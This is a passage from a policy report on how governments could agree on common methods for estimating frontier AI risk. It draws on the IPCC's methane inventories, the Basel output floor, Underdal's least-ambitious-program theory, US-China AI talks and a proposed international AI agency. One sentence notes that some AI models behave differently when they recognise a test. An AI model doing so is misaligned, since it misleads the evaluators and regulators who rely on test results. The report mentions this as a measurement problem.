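| UK | January 2027, with some trading rules in January 2028 | Joins the same schedule and reaches 72.5% in 2030 | Final rules published in January 2026 |
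| US | No final rules yet | No general output floor in the March 2026 proposal | The Federal Reserve is preparing to adopt final rules |

The EU's slow start makes a large difference. If the figures for the bank in the committee's example stayed the same, the output floor would have had no effect on it in 2025 and almost none in 2026:

| Year | Percentage | Lower limit | Figure the bank must use |
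|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 76 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 98 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

The EU has also softened the standardised calculation on which the output floor depends. Until the end of 2032, for example, banks can use a reduced risk weight of 65% for some companies without a credit rating, if they estimate the chance of default at 0.5% or less. The EU could extend such relief until 2036. Basel applies the floor only to a banking group as a whole, but the EU went further and generally applies it to individual subsidiaries as well.

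Governments have repeatedly justified delays by pointing to one another. The UK originally planned to start in January 2025. When its supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed the rules to 2027, it cited uncertainty about American timing and the competitiveness of the economy. The European Commission cited further delays in other major jurisdictions as a reason for postponing its trading rules a second time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025).

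The American reversal is the most striking. *Europe's next chore*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, reports that US representatives insisted during the 2017 negotiations on an output floor, a lower limit on the capital requirements of any bank that modelled its own. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that American regulators published a first proposal in July 2023, then withdrew it and issued new proposals in March 2026. The new version has no general output floor.

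This is a smaller retreat than it appears. Arnal and Lannoo explain that the US would stop its largest banks from using internal models for credit risk and operational risk, such as losses from fraud. An output floor makes little difference when most of the calculation is already standardised. The US would in effect make banks more comparable by removing their freedom to model these risks themselves, although regulators could still make the standard weights more lenient.

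Trading is the important exception, because banks would keep their own models for it. In some cases a bank could use the standardised figure when it was lower than the modelled one. The standardised figure would then cap the requirement, the opposite of what the Basel Committee intended. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the plan quickly led to calls in Europe for similar treatment.

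By December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives December 10 as the date of the vote.

It is hard to say whose rules end up strictest. The industry speaker on the Eurofi panel put the average ratio of top-quality capital at about 16% for EU banks and 13% for American ones. But European Central Bank researchers estimated that the largest EU banks would face stricter requirements under the American rules in force before the reform. They published few details of their method, so Arnal and Lannoo treat the result as a rough guide to the direction of the difference. Regulators still argue about this comparison after decades of common standards, partly because the output floor is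 only one of many rules that determine how much capital a bank holds.

### The features that mattered

A simple default made wide participation possible in the climate case. *Estimation of methane greenhouse gas emissions from livestock in Egypt* used IPCC factors of 62 kg of methane for dairy cows and 55 kg for other cattle because Egypt had none of its own. In banking, the standardised calculation also serves as a check on more ambitious estimates. The IPCC has no such limit, so Ethiopia could report 34 kg for rural cows if reviewers found its data sound. That suits a method that aims at the most accurate figure, but AI developers are more like banks, because a low estimate could save them the cost of extra safeguards or a delayed release.

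The invented calculation can show how a default might work for AI. Developer A had estimated 0.2 serious attacks a year and developer B 0.6. Suppose a custodian set standard inputs of 50 attempts a year, a 0.01 chance of success and a model that doubles that chance, which gives 1 attack a year. If developers could report no less than 72.5% of that figure, A and B would both have to report 0.725. The figures would match, and neither developer could gain much from choosing favourable definitions. But a regulator couldn't tell from them which model was more dangerous. Developers would need a way to report a lower figure if they had good evidence, and someone outside the company would have to check that evidence.

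Common test cases are easier to copy. The AI safety institutes have already given the same model the same tasks, but they compared scores, not risk estimates. In a closer equivalent of the Basel exercise, several developers would receive an identical description of an imaginary model, with its test results, safeguards and likely users, and each would estimate the chance of a specified harm. They would not have to share an unreleased model or any dangerous transcripts. The results would show whether the developers disagree about the order of the risks or only about their size, which nobody knows yet.

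Outside review worked best when reviewers could see the underlying data. UN reviewers can ask a country how much its cows weigh, and the European Central Bank could examine banks' models and make the banks change their figures. In AI, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having this access, because it receives developers' risk reports.

A legal duty gave the IPCC's guidelines much of their force, but it also locked in an old version. A duty to use an AI method would need a procedure for adopting updates, or the law could still require a 2027 method long after developers had begun building very different systems. The Basel Committee's agreements had a different weakness, because each member had to pass its own rules and could reopen the bargain when it did so.

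### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IPCC and the Basel Committee built their methods on long records of what they wanted to estimate. Scientists have measured the methane from cattle, and banks have decades of data on ordinary loans. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI, so the standard inputs in the invented example would come mostly from expert judgement. Cyberattacks are common enough to be a partial exception, but attackers adapt, and the rare attack that causes a catastrophe may not resemble the common ones.

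Sovereign debt is a better parallel for AI risk than mortgages. Governments rarely default, and the banks' estimates for them were the furthest apart even though the banks had common rules, large risk departments and supervisors. AI developers have weaker common rules and less data, so their estimates would very likely differ more.

Errors would also be harder to detect. Atmospheric measurements can expose an inventory that is badly wrong, and loan losses eventually expose a bank that has been too optimistic. If a developer estimates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe and nothing happens for five years, the result says little. With a true annual chance of 10%, five years without a catastrophe would still happen more often than not:

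0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a cow's methane emissions do not depend on whether its owner is filling in a survey.

The difference in speed may be the most serious. The IPCC could wait 13 years to update its methods because a dairy cow in 2019 was still much like one in 2006, and even then some factors went out of date. Basel published its portfolio exercise in 2013 and agreed on the output floor in 2017, but the floor will not be fully in force in the EU until 2030. An AI custodian that worked at that pace would publish estimates for models that companies had long since replaced. A custodian could separate equations from default factors, as the IPCC does, and update the factors several times a year, but new abilities may create routes to harm that the equations do not include.

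## Does agreement among governments settle at the least ambitious member?

The Basel Committee's members agreed on an output floor, and then several of them delayed or softened it at home. According to an older theory in political science, agreements are weakened earlier, during negotiation, because if every government must consent, the least willing one decides how strict the text can be. The AI bodies fit this theory only in part. Their common texts are weaker than some members' own rules, but there is no sign that the texts have held any member back. The biggest gap in the texts is the lack of a procedure for estimating a risk, and the rules that governments wrote on their own lack one too.

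### Underdal's law

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal set out the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Under this law, where all significant parties must agree, and they judge a proposal only on its own merits, they will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006).

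Underdal started from three assumptions, which he regarded as simplifications: international decisions are mostly negotiated agreements, so each state has to consent; states weigh the expected consequences of each option; and they care only about their own gains, not what other states get. He accepted that arguments, side payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant state.

In 1998 he narrowed the claim. Only a "pivotal" state, one the others cannot do without, has a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, took effect even though the United States had repudiated it.

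Whether governments need US support on AI depends on what they are trying to produce. Bengio's team could publish the second edition of the Report without it, because a review of evidence is just as accurate with 29 supporting countries as with 30. But a common test method without the US would not cover most of the leading developers outside China.

### Ten members and ten levels of strictness

An invented example shows how much depends on the voting rule. Ten members want a common test method and can choose a strictness level from 1 to 10. Member 1 prefers level 1, member 2 prefers level 2, and so on. Each accepts any level up to its own preference and rejects anything stricter. Then:

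highest level that can pass = 10 − votes needed + 1

| Decision rule | Votes needed | Highest level that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10 | 1 |
| Three-quarters majority | 8 | 3 |
| Two-thirds majority | 7 | 4 |
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 |

If the ten members must agree unanimously, they settle on level 1, although nine of them wanted a stricter text. If a simple majority is enough, they settle on level 5, near the middle of the range, and four members get a stricter text than they wanted.

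If level 1 is only a minimum, member 10, the strictest, can still apply level 10 at home, but its results will no longer be comparable with other members' results. A regulator could not tell whether a model that failed at level 10 was worse than one that passed at level 1. Member 10 could also run the level 1 test and publish both results, but the comparable result would then come from the least demanding test, which may be too easy to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

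Side payments can raise the level a little. Suppose each step up costs $3 million a year for every member that does not want it and is worth $1 million to every member that does.

| Step | Cost to unwilling members | Value to the others | Can the others pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 1 × $3 million = $3 million | 9 × $1 million = $9 million | Yes |
| Level 2 to 3 | 2 × $3 million = $6 million | 8 × $1 million = $8 million | Yes |
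| Level 3 to 4 | 3 × $3 million = $9 million | 7 × $1 million = $7 million | No |

The strict members can make the agreement two steps stricter by compensating reluctant members, but beyond that there are too many to compensate. In practice, the compensation might be technical help or access to something the reluctant member wants.

The strict members could also form their own group. If members 6 to 10 did this and decided unanimously, they would agree on level 6, which is higher than a simple majority of all ten would accept. But if most frontier developers are based in member 1, the group's method would apply to few of them.

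### Where the law stops applying

Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law covers fewer cases than people assume. It does not fit the many organisations that vote by majority. It also assumes that each state decides for itself if there is no agreement. That is usually true of a first agreement, but if states later fail to agree on a new text, the old one often stays in force.

Once a text has been agreed, a unanimity rule protects it, because any member can block a proposal to weaken it. In 1996 and 1997 a group of governments led by the UK made the least ambitious proposal, which was to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. It failed because amending the EU's treaties required every member's consent.

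The order of votes can matter too. Suppose one member prefers a strict plan and another a lenient one, but both would accept either plan over nothing. If they vote on the strict plan first, the member who prefers the lenient plan can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the lenient one. The reverse happens if they vote on the lenient plan first. So a government that controls the agenda, or writes the first draft, may influence the result more than its single vote suggests. The American draft behind the Network's guidance may be an example, but the members have published nothing about how they used it in negotiations.

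Unanimity protects an existing AI method less than it appears to. Fritz Scharpf, whose work Hovi and Sprinz discuss, warned that policies often become worse as circumstances change, while a single satisfied member can prevent their replacement. He called this the joint decision trap. An AI method can get weaker even if its text stays the same. If ten governments agreed on a hard benchmark and every new model reached the maximum score a year later, the benchmark would no longer provide useful information about new models.

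It can also be hard to say which of two texts is more ambitious. Hovi and Sprinz count a programme as more ambitious if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority above the state, but they concede that these criteria can conflict. The OECD's 2026 revision, for example, covered more subjects and more kinds of organisation but added little to what was expected of frontier developers.

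### How strict rules spread without agreement

Strict rules can also spread without negotiation. If a market is too large for companies to abandon, they have to follow its rules there. They will probably follow those rules everywhere if doing so costs less than making separate versions of a product. This is often called the Brussels effect, because the EU has often been the large market.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $20 million a year on a separate European version of its model, or $8 million on applying the European rules in all its other markets. It would apply the rules everywhere. If the separate version cost only $5 million, the developer would choose that instead and follow the strict rules only in the EU.

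Risk assessments should spread between countries more easily than most things, because they mainly concern the model rather than where it is used. A developer that has estimated a model's risks for the EU can reuse most of that work in other countries. But it sends its European risk report to the AI Office, so regulators elsewhere may never see it. Decisions are also easier to separate by country than assessments are, since a company can delay a model in Europe and release it everywhere else.

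The first OECD reports offer some support because, as Hersey noted, organisations often named EU legislation as an influence. Most of them had filed in April 2025, so at least some companies were already paying attention to EU rules before the EU had finished its Code of Practice.

Still, this is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Some of the organisations were European and would have named EU law anyway, and any company has a reason to look prepared for a regulator. Naming a law does not show that a company changed its practices outside Europe. Better evidence would be an American developer introducing a specific practice worldwide, such as a new kind of risk model, because the EU required it. The OECD could ask about this directly.

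### Three tests on the AI bodies

If Underdal's law explains the AI texts, they should be weaker than what the more ambitious members do themselves. In a more worrying version of the theory, the common text would also stop those members from going further, or governments would produce it only after national authorities had done the work.

| | Weaker than members' own practice? | Did it stop members going further? | Later than national work? |
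|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Yes. The EU requires risk estimates and the OECD does not ask for them | No sign of it. The EU finished its Code after version 1 | Mixed. Version 1 came before the EU's Code, version 2.0 after it |
| Network guidance | Yes. The American draft has more on reporting, and the EU requires risk modelling | No sign of it. The US has since drafted advice on uplift studies | Yes, by about six months |
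| The Report | Hard to compare, because it sets no rules | No sign of it | No clear national equivalent |

The Network is the fairest test of the law, because its ten members agreed on the guidance together. The result fits the law's prediction of a weak text, but not the fear that the text would restrict what members can do. California, New York and Illinois have also gone further than the OECD framework, although American states are not themselves parties to any of the three bodies.

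Finding no sign that international guidance weakens national plans is only limited evidence that it doesn't. A government that quietly dropped a stricter plan because an international text already existed would leave little trace, and the Network's guidance was less than five months old in early December 2026. The effect would be most likely in countries with no method of their own, where officials might treat the common text as all they need, but nobody appears to have studied this.

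The Report suggests that when a reluctant government has no veto, disagreement leads to fewer supporters rather than a weaker text.

### How slowly the methods change

A text agreed late can be as unhelpful as a weak one. In September 2024, Belfield expected that only a few companies would be able to train frontier models, and only once or twice a year (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). At that rate, a custodian could almost have reviewed its method between one model and the next.

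A faster pace would leave much less time. Suppose one company releases a new model every two months. The last column of the table shows how many models the company would release while a body prepared its next text, if that text took as long as the last one.

| Body | Period | Interval | Releases by one company at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Version 1 to version 2.0 | Nearly 16 months | About 8 |
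| The Network | Launch to first guidance | 20 months | About 10 |
| The Report | First edition to second edition | About 12 months | About 6 |
| The Report | First edition to First Key Update | About 9 months | 4 or 5 |

The last column may exaggerate the problem, because several releases may be versions of one underlying model and most new models do not require a new method. But if even one release in five did, two such models would come out during each update by a body that took 20 months over a text.

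The intervals fall in roughly the order one would expect if agreement takes time. Bengio could decide alone and was quickest, while the ten members of the Network were slowest. However, the Network was new and spent its first year learning how to run tests, so the time it takes to publish its second piece of guidance will be a better comparison.

### Reluctant governments and other causes

A reluctant government is only one possible cause of a weak text, and each cause should leave different evidence.

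| Possible cause | What one would expect to find | What the AI cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling governments | Some members have stricter texts on the same point | True of advice on reporting results |
| Immature science | The gap exists even where one authority decides alone | True of risk estimates, for which the EU's Code gives no calculation |
| Secrecy | Gaps where companies or security agencies hold the evidence | No joint tests of unreleased models, and undisclosed American test metrics |
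| Small budgets | Members support a practice that few can carry out | Many governments have weak technical capacity |
| Voluntary participation | Questions stay easy enough to keep companies involved | The OECD does not ask for test scores or risk estimates |

Immature science best explains why the risk method is missing. The EU did not need American or Chinese consent to write its Code, yet it still left out the calculation. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé illustrate the difficulty in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), where someone may know that an AI system can help with certain hacking tasks but have no idea how many more attacks will follow across an economy.

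Companies know much more about their systems than policymakers do. Governments that were more willing to act would not solve that problem unless they were also willing to demand access.

Governments that disagree about regulation still seem able to agree about the science. Tiedrich (2026) writes in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that the EU, China and the US have chosen different ways to govern AI, but a consensus is emerging across jurisdictions that current evaluations fall short. Governments can use the same test even if they disagree about whether to make it compulsory. That is a good reason to begin with measurement, as the Network did.

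The most useful evidence on budgets comes from China, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment did not measure spending, so it shows a shortage of capacity but not whether money is the cause. Whatever the cause, a government without evaluators cannot do much with a demanding method, even if it votes for one.

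Voluntary participation best explains the OECD's mild questions. A company that finds the form too intrusive can decline to file it, so each developer has something like a veto over its own coverage. Underdal's law concerns states, but the same logic applies to these companies, several of which helped write the questions.

Régis and colleagues would put less weight on estimates. They recommend that governments also reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and stay able to adapt. A hospital with good backups will cope better with a cyberattack whether the likelihood of the attack was 1% or 10%. This is sensible advice for the many governments that have no frontier developers to regulate. It does not help a regulator decide whether a company may release a particular model, and a rough estimate is still better than none for that decision.

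### Who is inside and who is outside

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and none of the three bodies fully includes both countries.

| Country | Some of its developers | OECD framework open to them? | Government in the Network? | Government backed the 2026 Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | No | No | Yes |
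| France | Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese developers' absence from the OECD framework and the Network is not evidence that they oppose common methods. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference study, alongside the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, which had also helped to shape the OECD's first questionnaire. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel for the Report's first edition, helped lead the study. It calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The study does not, according to its disclaimer, represent the position of any contributor, institution or country, so nobody has committed to anything. But its contributors would be an obvious group for the Network's members to talk to.

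### What the US-China talks add

The two governments have also begun to talk directly. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had held a first dialogue by late September, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

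During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

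The White House announced that the United States and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement, *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but it would matter more if the two governments had to agree on what counts as an incident.

The talks came closest to addressing risk methods in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes'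 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

After the summit, Bessent presented a different result as one of its major achievements, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no exchange of testing practices. Officials may have exchanged them in private or left that for a later meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

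So far the talks have added a line of communication, and perhaps some trust, but no method. They could still matter a great deal. In the ten-member example, an agreement between only two members would be as strict as the more lenient of them allowed. If those two were the US and China, it would also cover nearly all the largest developers, which no group of willing but smaller countries could achieve. But the two governments disagree on where to take the work next. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

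### Four ways to raise the level

A common minimum with stricter tiers above it, as in the IPCC guidelines, is the easiest change to negotiate because the least willing member gives up almost nothing. The main objection is that governments and companies may treat the minimum as sufficient. A custodian could reduce this danger by making the stricter tiers compulsory for the most capable models. For instance, any developer could run the basic automated tests, but those whose models scored above a threshold would also have to run agent tests and uplift studies. The reluctant members would have to agree to that requirement too, so tiers mostly postpone the disagreement.

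Majority voting would prevent the least ambitious member from blocking a stricter agreement. It worked in the EU in the late 1980s, when negotiations over catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity and succeeded after the voting rule changed. But outvoted members may leave or ignore the result. Leaving the EU over car exhaust rules was not a realistic option, whereas a government would lose almost nothing by leaving the Network.

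A new voting rule might not even change how members behave. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce data on decision rules in international environmental agreements:

| Decision rule | Share of formal rules | Share of rules in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | 47% | 79% |
| Qualified majority | 22% | 8% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |

Governments often look for consensus even when they could vote, presumably because they need the losing side to carry out the decision.

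Governments could also let a technical secretariat update parts of the method without a new agreement. In the invented calculation of attacks per year, they could agree on the formula once and let the staff change the factor by which a model raises an attacker's chance of success. If new studies suggested 3 instead of 2, the staff would publish the evidence, and the new factor would apply after 30 days unless a majority of governments rejected it. A reluctant member would then need allies to block an update that it could block alone under unanimity.

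Critics would reasonably ask who gave the staff this authority. With so little data, the choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 is partly a judgement, and it could decide whether a company has to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Governments would probably want narrow limits on how much the staff could change a factor at one time. Companies would want a right of appeal, which would slow the process again.

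A smaller group of willing states could avoid most of these negotiations. Its main weakness is that the US and China would probably stay outside, at least at first. To influence their developers, the group would need to be a large market. If the EU, Japan, the UK and Canada all required the same risk assessment, American developers would have a strong reason to carry it out, even without the US government's consent. This would work less well for open-weight models, which people can download without the developer selling anything in their country. Developers could also withhold their best models from the group, and its members might then face domestic pressure to relax the rules.

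### An international AI agency

Belfield proposes a much more ambitious body, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards, and monitor whether countries apply them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the institutes' network. Members would first run evaluations and develop the network, then agree on safeguards at AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

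To persuade reluctant states, Belfield suggests allowing only countries that meet the agency's standards to import advanced AI chips. In Underdal's terms, this is a side payment or a threat, depending on whether a country already has the chips. Few companies can make the equipment needed to produce these chips, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

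The proposal answers two questions that the existing bodies leave open: who would check compliance, and why a reluctant government would accept the checks. But it depends on assumptions that have become less secure since 2024. Belfield assumes progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and concedes the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites made large data centres unnecessary.

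The main objection is political, because the US would have to give up some control over its chip policy. It currently restricts chips to stay ahead of China, whatever China does about safety. The US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to AsiaOne. If China could not get the best chips by complying, it would have little reason to comply. The incentive may also be shrinking. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the most advanced Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

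Belfield acknowledges that building such institutions may take years or decades. But the early steps do not depend on the rest. Institutes could run joint evaluations of unreleased models and agree on safeguards without an agency, an inspectorate or a treaty on chips.
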